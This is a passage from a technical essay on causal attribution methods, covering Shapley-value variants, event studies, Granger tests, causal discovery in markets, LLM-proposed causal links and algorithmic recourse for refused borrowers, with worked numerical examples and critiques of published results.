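X₁ is the root cause, and it contributes to T exactly as much as the noise Y does. Yet the root-cause ordering, although it is meant to find root causes, gives the later variable, X₂, three times the credit of X₁. This happens because knowing X₁ alone reveals little about the square of a sum, and X₂ gets the credit for everything the two variables reveal together.

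The pattern also appears in real data. Kelen and colleagues predict violent crime in American communities from two correlated features, the share of people aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who never married. Separately, these features explain 7.6% and 9.2% of the variance, and together they explain 22.7%. Whichever feature comes second in the order therefore gets 13 to 15 percentage points, well above what it explains alone.

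Their remedy is to explain a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature and so leaves out most interactions. In the crime example, the pair then accounts for only 10.8%, and the later feature gets less than it explains alone, as intended. The restriction also makes the model less accurate. With all 124 features, the unexplained variance rises from 38% to 41%, and in a dataset on air pollution in Chinese cities, from 63% to 83%. An additive model also seems a poor fit for losses like the $800 one, where the investigator needs to find the interaction.

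Kelen and colleagues still consider the asymmetric version very effective when there are no such interactions. Heskes and colleagues think it may be preferable when causes have a clear order in time, but they warn that it is more sensitive to mistakes in the graph. Even an arrow of zero strength between two independent features can move all the credit from one to the other.

Restricting the orders reduces the amount of computation. In a mobile-phone network with ten groups of features, Kelen and colleagues had to consider only 1,134 of the 3.6 million possible orders, which meant training 62 models. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) shows that exact asymmetric scores can be quick to compute in some settings where ordinary SHAP scores are intractable, and presents a sampling method for general graphs.

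### Scoring the arrows

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values divide one total among the features, so a feature can lose credit because one of its effects is also a feature. This is why job loss got 0.2 instead of 0.4. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids the problem by scoring the arrows of the graph.

Take the model that outputs 0.8 times the missed payment plus 0.2 times the job loss. Compare an applicant who lost a job, and missed a payment because of it, with one who did neither. The output rises from 0 to 1, and Shapley Flow assigns:

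| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Job loss → missed payment | 0.8 |
| Missed payment → output | 0.8 |
| Job loss → output | 0.2 |

If the graph is cut anywhere between its starting points and the output, the values on the arrows that cross the cut add up to 1. A feature's total is the sum of the values on its outgoing arrows, which is 1.0 for job loss and 0.8 for the missed payment. The features no longer have to share a fixed sum, and the investigator can see which route a difference took to the output.

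The calculation removes an arrow by letting the variable at its head keep using the comparison applicant's value. For models with interactions, it averages over different sequences for switching on the arrows. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that these sequences follow each path through the graph in depth-first order, so that adding detail to the graph does not change an arrow's credit.

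Shapley Flow would suit the airline headline, which could affect the sale through several paths. But it needs the whole graph and an equation for every variable in it. An investigator may be able to write those down for the agent's own software, which is open to inspection, but doing so for borrowers or markets is much harder.

### What the tests of Causal SHAP measured

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to do without an expert's graph. Their program learns one from the data, estimates the strength of each arrow, and uses a value function like that of Heskes and colleagues. It then multiplies each feature's score by

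γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|

where Wᵢ is the feature's estimated total effect on the real outcome. Finally it rescales the scores so that they add up to the usual total.

The main test uses simulated data on 1,000 people, in which smoking and stress raise both the risk of lung cancer and coffee drinking, but coffee has no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gives coffee a score of exactly zero, while the version of SHAP that treats features as independent gives it 1.82. Ng and colleagues use SHAP scores from a model trained without the coffee data as a reference. Most of the "root mean squared errors" in the paper are sums of squared errors, but the correct values can be calculated from the printed scores. For smoking and stress together, the corrected error is 0.09 for Causal SHAP, 0.90 for independent SHAP, 1.28 for the asymmetric version and 2.16 for Shapley Flow. In a second simulation, about heart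 disease, Causal SHAP has a smaller lead, with an error of 1.01 on the scores for diet and sleep, against 1.32 for Shapley Flow.

I doubt that zero is the right score for coffee if the goal is to explain the model. Independent SHAP is a marginal method, so its score of 1.82 suggests that the model does use the coffee entry. Causal SHAP gives zero because γ depends on what causes cancer, regardless of what the model uses. A lender checking whether a model relies on a proxy would see a zero for that proxy and could miss the fault. The reference scores are also for a different model, which could not have used coffee.

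Ng and colleagues also ran an insertion test on two medical datasets. They fed features to a model from the highest-scoring to the lowest and recorded how well it predicted at each stage. The accuracy measure was AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Causal SHAP | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 0.8594 | 0.8589 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.6271 | 0.6263 |

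Results varied by about 0.02 across five runs, so these leads are not meaningful. Causes would not score higher on this test anyway, because a good proxy improves predictions as much as a cause does. None of the four datasets is financial.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Causal SHAP mixes a question about the model with a question about the world. Martin and Haufe ask only about the world. Their cc-Shapley value, short for "causal context", replaces the model's output with the true outcome Y:

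φ(X_j) = Σ (Shapley weight of S) × ( E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ] )

In the formula, the context features, S, are set by intervention, while the feature of interest, X_j, is only observed. The score therefore measures what X_j indicates about the outcome when the other features cannot distort the comparison.

In the diabetes example, large breakfasts seemed to protect against the disease because they explained away a high glucose reading. If somebody sets the reading by hand, breakfast has nothing left to explain and scores zero. Glucose keeps a positive score because it carries information about diabetes. The car purchase that accounted for a fall in an applicant's bank balance would also score zero, as long as buying a car has no link to financial trouble. Martin and Haufe find that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give breakfast a negative score, which is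 correct for the model but misleading about patients. Intervening on every feature would not work either, because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes and both would score zero.

Martin and Haufe ran three tests and present the results as plots, without an overall error score. In the first, they generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and examined how adding a second feature changed the apparent importance of a first. Where the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it changed the first feature's coefficient substantially, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. In the second test, the simulation with body mass index, cc-Shapley restored the index's positive score. The third used measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph biologists have worked out. Two of the proteins, PKC and P38, had mixed or negative Shapley values,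 and cc-Shapley moved these values closer to the weak positive association that each protein shows on its own.

The protein data have no true importance scores to compare with, so that result shows only that cc-Shapley behaves as designed. Its scores also no longer add up to the prediction, and computing them requires fitting two models for every feature and every context. Martin and Haufe also assume that the graph is correct and that nothing outside it confounds the variables.

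### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information cancels the benefit of their method, and advise users to have an expert check it. In the three stories, an investigator who assumes that job loss causes missed payments, when a recession caused both, gives job loss a score of 0.2 or 0.4 instead of 0. The investigator can't detect the mistake from the output, because the scores add up to 0.5 either way and the wrong graph fits the data perfectly.

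Some methods require only partial knowledge of the causal graph. Frye and colleagues use only the causal relations that the user is sure of, and average over all feature orders consistent with them. Heskes and colleagues let the user sort features into ordered groups, such as economic conditions, then employment and income, then payment behaviour. Arrows between groups run only from earlier groups to later ones. For each group, the user also states whether its features move together because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. *shapr* (2025), an R and Python package, implements both approaches.

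This reduces the knowledge required, but the knowledge still needed can determine the attribution. When job loss and the missed payment are in one group, job loss gets an attribution of 0 if the user marks the group as confounded and 0.2 if the user marks it as interacting.

Hidden confounders are harder to deal with, because the user does not know what to mark. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the confounding among the recorded variables. In the airline agent's records, a warning seemed to raise the chance of a sale by 68 percentage points, of which 48 were confounding. The method attributes all 48 to the state of the market. If there were several recorded confounders, it would show how much each contributed. But it assumes that adjusting for the recorded variables removes all the confounding, so it cannot reveal a confounder that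 nobody recorded.

Statisticians use sensitivity analysis to work out how far the answer could move if a hidden confounder existed. In the credit example, we need v(job loss), the share of applicants who would miss a payment if everyone lost their job. Half of them did lose it, and 90% of those missed a payment, which contributes 0.45. The other half kept their jobs, and we don't know how many of them would have missed a payment otherwise, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. That puts v(job loss) between 0.45 and 0.95, the causal score of job loss between −0.025 and 0.225, and the score of the missed payment between 0.275 and 0.525. No hidden confounder, however strong, could make job loss the more important of the two, but its score could be zero, so we can't tell from the data whether job loss mattered at all.

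## Can the causes of market movements be identified?

A lender can at least sketch a causal graph of how people come to miss payments, but nobody has a comparable graph for share prices. Financial agents still write sentences such as "the stock fell because of the guidance cut", meaning that the price fell because the company lowered its own profit forecast. This claim about the cause of the market movement can be false even if the guidance cut did cause the agent to sell.

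The claim also implies the counterfactual that without the cut, the price would have fallen less or not at all. Since nobody can rerun the trading day without the announcement, economists have to estimate how the price would have moved.

### Event studies and natural experiments

An event study estimates the return that a share would have had on an ordinary day and subtracts it from the actual return. The simplest version fits a line to about 250 earlier trading days:

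R = α + βM + ε

Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return and ε is the part of the share's return that the line doesn't explain. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and ε has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. On the day of the guidance cut, the market falls 2.5% and the share falls 8%. The line predicts a fall of 3%, so the "abnormal return" is −5%, about three standard deviations from zero.

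This is good evidence that something unusual happened to the company that day, but it may not have been the guidance cut. If the chief executive resigned in the same announcement, the abnormal return is still −5%, and we can't tell from the day's closing price how much of it each event caused. An event study can also miss a real cause. If investors expected the cut, the price may have fallen weeks earlier, leaving no abnormal return on the day of the announcement.

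The result also depends on the period the researcher chooses. Suppose the pension fund's selling caused the airline's shares to fall, but a researcher suspects the headline about pay talks. The return from the open at $52 to the low of $50 is −3.8%, which seems to confirm the suspicion, but the return from the open to the close at $53 is +1.9%.

Averaging over many guidance cuts removes some of this noise, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. It doesn't separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of anything that regularly accompanies them, such as poor results in the same report. Even a precise average doesn't show what moved one company's price on one day.

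In a natural experiment, chance or something close to it decides which companies an event affects. Suppose an index contains the 1,000 largest companies, and funds that track it must sell their shares in any company that drops out. Companies just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so if those that drop out do worse on average, forced selling is the likely reason. This would be useful evidence about the kind of selling that hit the airline. Guidance cuts rarely allow this kind of comparison, because companies choose when to make them.

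### Granger causality tests prediction

Much financial research uses a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. It asks whether past values of X improve a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past:

Yₜ = a + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + error

If at least one of the c coefficients differs from zero, X "Granger-causes" Y. López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, point out that a rooster's crowing Granger-causes sunrise. The sun would still rise if somebody silenced the rooster, but the test involves no such intervention.

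Many market variables predict a price without causing it to move. Suppose a jump in the oil price lowers the share price of a large airline within a minute, and that of a small, rarely traded airline five minutes later. The large airline's returns then predict, and so Granger-cause, the small airline's returns. But if somebody pushed down the large airline's price by selling a block of its shares, the small airline's price would not change.

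Granger's test can also miss a real cause. If investors react to guidance cuts within seconds, yesterday's cuts don't help to predict today's returns, and a test on daily data won't detect the effect. This error is more likely in fast, efficient markets. The test is still useful to someone who only wants a forecast, because it measures whether one variable helps to predict another.

### Learning the arrows from data

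Causal discovery algorithms try to find the graph itself. One of the best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which tests which variables are independent of each other and which become independent when others are held fixed. Take 400 invented records, each covering one company on one day:

| Guidance cut | Large fund selling | Records | Price fell |
|---|---|---|---|
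| Yes | Yes | 100 | 90 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 60 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 60 |
| No | No | 100 | 10 |

The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line between any two that are independent. Funds sell on half of the days with a guidance cut and half of the days without one, so the algorithm removes the line between cuts and selling. The price falls on 75% of the days with a cut and 35% of the days without one, so the line between cuts and price falls stays for now. The algorithm then repeats this comparison with fund selling held fixed. On days when funds sell, the price falls 90% of the time with a cut and 60% without one. On days when they don't, it falls 60% of the time with a cut and 10% without one. Cuts and price falls are still associated in both groups, so the algorithm keeps the line between them. It also keeps the line between selling and price falls,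 which remain associated when cuts are held fixed.

This leaves cut – fall – selling, without any arrowheads. If the price fall caused the other two, or lay on a causal path from one to the other, cuts and selling would normally be associated. They are independent, so both arrows must point to the price fall:

guidance cut → price fall ← fund selling

A price fall here is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables. Looking only at the 220 days when the price fell makes the two causes appear related. Of those days, a guidance cut occurred on 60% of the ones with fund selling and 86% of the ones without it.

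The algorithm is often less successful. Suppose the oil price has a correlation of −0.8 with one airline's returns and −0.5 with another's, and the two airlines' returns have a correlation of 0.4. Since 0.4 equals −0.8 × −0.5, the airlines' returns are unrelated once the oil price is held fixed (assuming linear relationships), so the algorithm removes the line between them. But the remaining lines fit three graphs equally well. Oil may drive both airlines, or either airline may drive oil, which then drives the other. We choose the first graph because we know, independently of the correlations, that an airline's share price doesn't set the price of oil.

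### Why markets strain the assumptions

The PC algorithm needs strong assumptions to find the right causal arrows, and even then it finds only those the data can determine. The data must include every common cause of two or more of the variables. The graph can't contain loops, and separate effects must not cancel out. There must also be enough observations, all produced by the same mechanism.

Market mechanisms do change. *When Correlations Break* (Tancrez, 2026) describes how investors relied for two decades on government bonds to rise when shares fell, until both fell together in 2022 as inflation surged and the Federal Reserve tightened policy. Pooling data from two such regimes can hide a causal relationship. If a variable raises share prices in the first period and lowers them equally in the second, the overall correlation may be zero, and the algorithm removes an arrow that represents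 a real causal link. Splitting the data avoids this, but requires knowing when the regime changed and leaves fewer observations for each period.

Markets also have feedback. A falling price can force investors who have borrowed money to sell, which lowers the price further. Minute by minute, each step causes the next, but daily data combine the steps, so the price fall and the selling appear to cause each other.

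Common shocks can also produce false arrows. An interest-rate decision can move thousands of prices in the same second, and if the data omit what investors expected, the algorithm may connect those prices to one another. Some algorithms allow for hidden causes, but they usually return a less definite graph.

The same shocks reduce the amount of evidence. Suppose a researcher studies 100 guidance cuts whose abnormal returns have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 because many of the cuts occurred in the same downturn. The average abnormal return is then only as precise as an average from about nine independent cuts (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)). A thousand equally correlated cuts would give the precision of fewer than ten independent cuts.

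### The case for causal factor investing

Despite these difficulties, López de Prado and Zoonekynd, who lead quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, argue that investors need causal graphs. They study factor investing, which means buying shares with a measurable trait, such as a low price relative to the company's book value, in the hope of earning a higher return. Researchers have published hundreds of these factors, and most have had disappointing returns in practice.

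Other finance researchers blame luck, since anyone who tests enough factors will find some that worked in the past. Another explanation is that investors competed the profits away after publication, and a third is that market conditions changed. López de Prado and Zoonekynd think these explanations may be partly true but leave out a more basic mistake in choosing control variables, the extra variables that a regression holds fixed.

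A regression can go wrong by leaving out a confounder, such as a company's debt if it affects both the book-to-market ratio and the return. It can also go wrong by including a collider, like the glucose reading in the breakfast example. A collider tends to improve the fit, so a researcher who picks the best-fitting model will often include one. An investor can't profit from that better fit, because the collider's value is known only after the return it helps to "explain".

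One of their examples uses the Chilean version of Barra, a family of commercial models that divide share returns among factors. They explain the daily return of the "earnings yield" factor, which favours shares with high earnings relative to price, by the return of the "growth" factor:

| Variables in the regression | Coefficient of growth | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.0817 | 0.0964 |
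| Growth and earnings quality | −0.0280 | 0.2316 |

Adding earnings quality to the regression more than doubles adjusted R², the share of the variation that the model explains, with a small penalty for extra variables, but it also reverses the sign of the coefficient on growth. López de Prado and Zoonekynd regard earnings quality as a collider here and the positive coefficient, from the regression without it, as correct. An investor who trusted the better-fitting model would therefore hedge in the wrong direction. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025) makes the same case more briefly and warns that such reversals lead investors to buy securities they should have sold.

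All of this depends on the graph, which the PC algorithm produced. López de Prado and Zoonekynd ran the algorithm on 85 Barra models and kept every arrow that appeared in at least a third of the graphs, so an arrow can be kept even if most of the graphs lack it. If earnings quality influences the other two factors, it is a confounder, and −0.0280 is the better estimate. The regression results are the same either way. The algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is hard to accept for factor returns from the same market on the same day.

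López de Prado and Zoonekynd list 26 such sign changes, but only 13 are distinct, because the long-term and short-term versions of each model give identical figures. Some of the coefficients are tiny (one in an emerging-markets model changes from 0.0003 to −0.0003), and the list gives no standard errors. They call the list partial and illustrative. It shows that the choice of controls can matter, but not that a portfolio built on their graph would have earned more. Their own checklist for investors sets a higher standard, which includes an economic rationale for the graph and the researcher's reasons for ruling out alternatives.

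There are few published replies. One, published by the CFA Institute in 2026, argues that investment research will probably not be "purely correlational or narrowly causal", and that researchers should state when a pattern is enough and when they need a mechanism. It adds that investors' trading helps shape the market, which suggests that even a correct causal graph could become outdated once enough people act on it. Other researchers defend the "virtue of complexity", the view that very large models predict returns better even when they overfit past data. López de Prado and Zoonekynd reply that colliders are common in financial data, so it is safer to include too few variables than too many.

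They accept that a model can forecast well without identifying causes. The dispute over whether investors need causal models is therefore partly about what the models are for. A fund that only wants to predict whether a share will fall tomorrow may find correlations sufficient, but an agent that writes that a share fell because of some event is making a causal claim and needs causal evidence for it.

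### Language models that propose causes

Language models can read far more news than a person can, and they readily suggest explanations. Tancrez, writing for GARP, an association of risk managers, describes a pipeline that treats these suggestions as hypotheses. From 313 news articles and 179 company filings, it extracted 297 events and proposed 190 causal links, each naming an asset, a direction and a channel through which the event affected the price. Of these links, 127 passed four statistical tests:

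- An event study checks for an abnormal return, after allowing for five standard factors.
- A cross-correlation analysis looks for the delay between movements in different markets.
- A Granger test checks whether events of this type predict the asset's returns.
- A local projection, which is a series of regressions, estimates the effect over longer and longer periods.

The pipeline weighs the language model's reasoning and the statistics equally, but rejects any link if the event study shows the price moving in the opposite direction. The rejection rule is sensible because an average alone could let a persuasive story outweigh contrary data.

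Passing the tests shows that an event came before an unusual price movement in the proposed direction, and that similar events had some predictive value. None of the tests checks the proposed channel. The pay-talks headline could pass the event study although it had no effect, and a hidden common cause could make an event pass all four tests.

Tancrez calls the four tests independent, but they use overlapping price data, and an event study and a local projection measure almost the same thing over short periods. If each test had a 5% chance of passing a false link, practically none of 190 false links would pass all four if the tests were independent, but nine or ten would if the tests always agreed. The number could be much higher if the search starts from large price movements and looks for news to match, which is how Tancrez introduces the method. An abnormal return is then expected even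 for a false link, because it prompted the search for a cause.

The article gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how many of the 127 links are real. A placebo test would help by attaching the same news to randomly chosen dates or unrelated companies and counting how many links still pass. Tancrez, founder of the firm that sells the product containing this pipeline, acknowledges that testing many hypotheses produces false discoveries and that a false mechanism can match the data by chance.

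Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, ask a similar question about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The price is roughly the market's estimate of the event's probability. They give a language model the prices before and after a movement and a list of recent news articles. The model then divides responsibility for the movement among the articles and a "no news" option, in percentages that add up to 100.

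One attribution looks right. The price of a contract on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates at its December 2025 meeting rose from 0.690 to 0.844. The language model gave a score of 0.95 to an article, published before the rise, reporting that the bank would consider the pros and cons of an increase. Yu and colleagues say only that the article "plausibly" carried the news that moved the price. No one can observe how the price would have moved that day without the article.

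Another attribution is clearly spurious. When a contract on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 fell from 0.320 to 0.225, the top article, with a score of 0.75, reported that Ethereum was trading flat. The fall later reversed. The model also attributed movements in several other Ethereum contracts to this article, whether they had risen or fallen. An article that fits rises and falls equally well can't explain why a contract moved in one direction rather than the other. The score was high because the article and the contract shared a topic, so a reader can't treat it as the probability that the article caused the movement.

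The choice of language model also makes a large difference. One model attributed 11.9% of the movements to news and a smaller one attributed 47.8%, so their answers about whether news was responsible must differ for at least 35.9% of the movements. Yu and colleagues have no record of the true causes to show which model is right.

The framework assumes that a single event drives each movement, which rules out joint causes. Interpreting its predictions causally also requires assuming that nothing else links the news to the later price movement once the model accounts for recent price history. Yu and colleagues accept that this is less plausible when the market generates its own news, and say that the framework is then only predictive. They studied two exchanges, and 42% of large movements reversed on Polymarket, compared with 17% on Kalshi. They suggest that heavier algorithmic trading on Polymarket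 may be the reason.

### Why a Bayesian network is not causal by default

A language model can draw a causal graph instead of naming a single cause. In *A Hybrid Architecture for Options Wheel Strategy Decisions*, Kuang and Lin (2025) built a trading system in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, draws one before each trade. The "wheel" strategy earns money by selling put options, which give the buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed "strike" price. If the buyer uses that right, which traders call assignment, the seller must buy the shares and then sells options on them.

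GPT-4 reads the market conditions and lists variables, such as volatility, strike price, assignment risk and profit, with arrows between them. It also chooses which past trades are relevant. The system uses those trades to fill in a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. In one table, the chance of assignment in a falling market is 2% for a conservative strike and 25% for an aggressive one. Ordinary software then combines the tables to calculate the likely outcome of a trade.

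A graph with such tables is a Bayesian network, a compact way to store probabilities whose arrows need not point from causes to effects. For the airline agent's 1,000 mornings, the arrow can go either way. If it goes from warning to sale, the network records a warning on 50% of mornings, and a sale on 84% of mornings with a warning and 16% of those without. If it goes from sale to warning, the network records a sale on 50% of mornings, and a warning on 84% of mornings with a sale and 16% of those without. Both networks reproduce the joint frequencies of warnings and sales. But if the arrows are read as causal, the first network implies that planting a warning raises the chance of a sale by 68 percentage points, and the second implies that it has no effect. The true effect was 20 points, which neither network can give because both leave out the state of the market.

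Kuang and Lin instruct GPT-4 to draw graphs of causal relationships rather than correlations, but the software checks only that the output has the right format and contains no loops. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous evidence that the graphs are causally accurate.

Profits wouldn't provide that evidence either, because a network with reversed arrows can make equally good predictions. The system earned 15.3% a year in backtests, compared with 11.2% for a fixed network that an expert designed. Some of the reported figures also conflict. The largest fall in the portfolio's value is 8.2% in the main results but 18.3% in the account of March 2020. The results also include no assignments, so it is unclear how past trades could have produced a 25% chance of one.

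At least one arrow in such a network can be tested directly, because the system chooses the strike price. In the past trades, the system may have picked conservative strikes mostly when the market was dangerous, so the 2% and 25% figures may reflect both the effect of the strike and the market conditions that led to it. If the system chose at random between acceptable strikes in some of its trades, the difference in outcomes between the strikes in those trades would measure the effect of the strike itself.

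## What can a refused borrower be told to change?

Explaining a refused loan is easier than explaining a price movement, because the lender can rerun its credit model on altered applications and see which ones the model approves. But a borrower can only change an application honestly by doing something, such as finding a better job or paying off a debt, and one action can alter several entries at once. To give good advice, the lender therefore has to predict how the borrower's action would change the application, as well as how the model would respond.

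### The nearest application that would succeed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). These describe how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The explanation assumes that every other input stays the same, and the applicant doesn't need to understand how the model works.

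Many different changes might lead to approval, so Wachter and colleagues search for the smallest one. They look for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f is the model, y′ is the score the applicant needs and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ until the altered application scores close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

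d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an applicant's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours answers that change only a few entries, which are easier to understand.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example that shows what the search does. A lender approves a loan if

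salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 scores 200,000, which is 25,000 short of approval. To make up the difference, either the salary has to rise to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000, with the other unchanged.

Which of these is nearer depends on the other applicants. Suppose the median absolute deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $5,000 for balances. The higher salary then has a distance of 1.25 and the higher balance a distance of 1, so the search returns the higher balance. If the deviation for salaries were $30,000, the higher salary would have a distance of 0.83 and the search would return it instead, even though the lender's rule and the applicant are the same. Wachter and colleagues accept that no single distance measure suits every case, and think that giving people several counterfactuals is often more helpful.

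A poor choice of distance can produce useless answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. When they used plain squared distance and allowed only valid values for race, one student's answer required an earlier grade average of 8.4, though the five students in the example had averages between 2.4 and 3.7. With the distance given above, the search left earlier grades alone and changed the exam score. For both black students it also changed their race to white, which shows that the network's prediction for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race alone isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

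Wachter and colleagues leave out any causal model of the person, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. Suppose a lending agent refuses an applicant because a tool has counted a $15,000 debt twice. If the lender explains that it would have approved the loan with a debt of $20,000 instead of $30,000, the applicant can see that the file is wrong. Correcting the entry changes nothing else about the applicant, so the explanation needs no causal model here, but it becomes unreliable when the applicant treats it as advice.

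### The cheapest action that would succeed

Recourse means the actions a person could take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues change the question from which application would succeed to what the applicant should do. They search for the set of interventions that requires the least effort and whose consequences lead to approval. They call this "recourse through minimal interventions", and later papers call it causal recourse.

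In their example, people save part of what they earn:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U is a personal term that stands for everything else that affects this applicant's balance, such as an inheritance or an expensive hobby. To predict the effect of a raise to $85,000, the lender goes through three stages:

1. Infer the personal term from the present application: U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Apply the action, do(salary = 85,000), and leave U and the equation for the balance as they were.
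3. Predict the result. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, so the score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is exactly enough.

The counterfactual about the airline agent followed the same stages, but the evidence there only narrowed the noise to a range. Here one application is enough to calculate the personal term exactly, because that term is added to the rest of the equation.

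The $10,000 raise is enough because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point directly and 1.5 points by increasing the balance. The counterfactual explanation gave a raise of $25,000 because it held the balance fixed, as if the applicant would save none of the extra salary.

Ignoring the effects of a change can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues note that finding a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment. Suppose the lender also gave 1,000 points for each month in the current job. An applicant who left a job after three years for one that paid $85,000 would gain 25,000 points from salary and savings but lose 36,000 for length of employment.

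Some features change only as a result of other changes. A borrower can't directly set a credit score, for example, but can pay bills on time and wait for it to rise. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish features that people can act on directly from those that can change only indirectly and those, such as race, that can't change.

They also distinguish replacing a value from adding to it. If a relative gives the applicant $2,000, the applicant presumably continues to save from salary as before. A raise to $81,000 is then enough, because the balance becomes 0.3 × 81,000 + 2,500 + 2,000 = $28,800. If the balance were instead fixed at $27,000, the applicant would need a salary of $90,000.

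The equation in this example doesn't include time. On the day of the raise, the applicant still has $25,000 in the bank and scores only 210,000. Saving the extra $3,000 takes a year at 30% of the extra salary, so "reapply when you earn $85,000" would be bad advice unless the applicant were also told how long to wait after the raise.

Whether the raise is the easier change depends on how effort is measured. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that feature in the data, so the extra $5,000 in the bank counts as about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise. But an applicant whose family would give them money and whose employer rarely gives raises would find the $5,000 easier to get. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) therefore fits recourse to what each person can change. Effort can also differ between groups of applicants, and *Effort-Centric Fairness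 in Lending Decisions* (2026) proposes equalizing it while training the credit model.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their causal method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a risky customer, the counterfactual method suggested waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan from 24 months to 22. By their formula, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the counterfactual method's advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal method's with one type of credit model and 65% more with another.

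These figures don't show that the advice would work. The causal search considers every action the older method could recommend, so its answer can't require more effort when measured by the same formula. Karimi and colleagues calculated the results of the actions from equations they had fitted to the data, and no borrower tried the advice.

### When the lender does not know the equations

A lender rarely knows how much of a raise a particular applicant would save. Suppose this applicant would save 20% of any extra salary instead of 30%. That rate fits the present application equally well if the personal term is 10,000 instead of 2,500. But a salary of $85,000 would then give a balance of only $27,000 and a score of 220,000, so the lender would refuse the applicant again. The applicant would need a salary of $87,500 to be approved.

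Collecting more applications may not reveal how much a raise would increase a borrower's balance. If people from rich families tend to have both higher salaries and larger balances, family wealth is a confounder, and the 0.3 in the equation overstates the effect of a raise. The three-stage calculation assumes there are no hidden confounders of this kind.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and offers two ways to give advice that will probably work. One averages over many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data. Suppose the lender's best estimate of the savings rate is 30%, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A raise to $85,000 then has a 50% chance of being enough, and the applicant needs about $87,000 for a 95% chance.

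The other way uses only the causal graph, with no assumption about the form of the equations, to estimate the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant. The applicant can then be told that "most people like you who did this would be approved", though this advice may be wrong for them.

### Passing the test or repaying the loan

So far the goal has been approval, but a borrower who wins approval and then defaults is worse off than before. Three statements to the applicant in the example are easy to confuse:

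- "We refused you because your balance and salary gave you too few points" is a reason for the refusal. It describes the decision and recommends nothing.
- "Borrow $5,000 from a relative and leave it in your account" is advice that changes the score. It would win approval, but the new debt makes the loan harder to repay.
- "Find a job that pays $85,000" is advice that probably improves repayment, and the score rises as a result.

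Many other actions can affect a credit model the way the relative's loan does. Suppose a model uses the share of available credit that a person has borrowed, and an applicant owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. Opening a second card with the same limit and never using it halves the share from 80% to 40%, although the applicant still owes $4,000. Researchers call this gaming, and causal recourse doesn't prevent it. The three stages would correctly predict that opening the card leads to approval, and because that takes ten minutes, the search for the easiest action may well select it.

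*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) replaces the goal. In simplified notation, ordinary causal recourse looks for the cheapest action A with

P( approval | do(A) ) ≥ t

and the improvement-focused version looks for the cheapest action with

P( repayment | do(A) ) ≥ t

where t is a required level of confidence, such as 90%. The unused card fails the new condition because it has no effect on repayment. A borrower who truly improves might still fail the old credit model, however, if that model reads symptoms that haven't caught up, so the paper also shows how to design a model for returning applicants that recognises the improvement.

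This approach requires more causal knowledge. The lender knows exactly how its model produces a score, but it has to estimate what makes people repay. It observes repayment only for the loans it granted, so its evidence excludes the refused applicants who need the advice.

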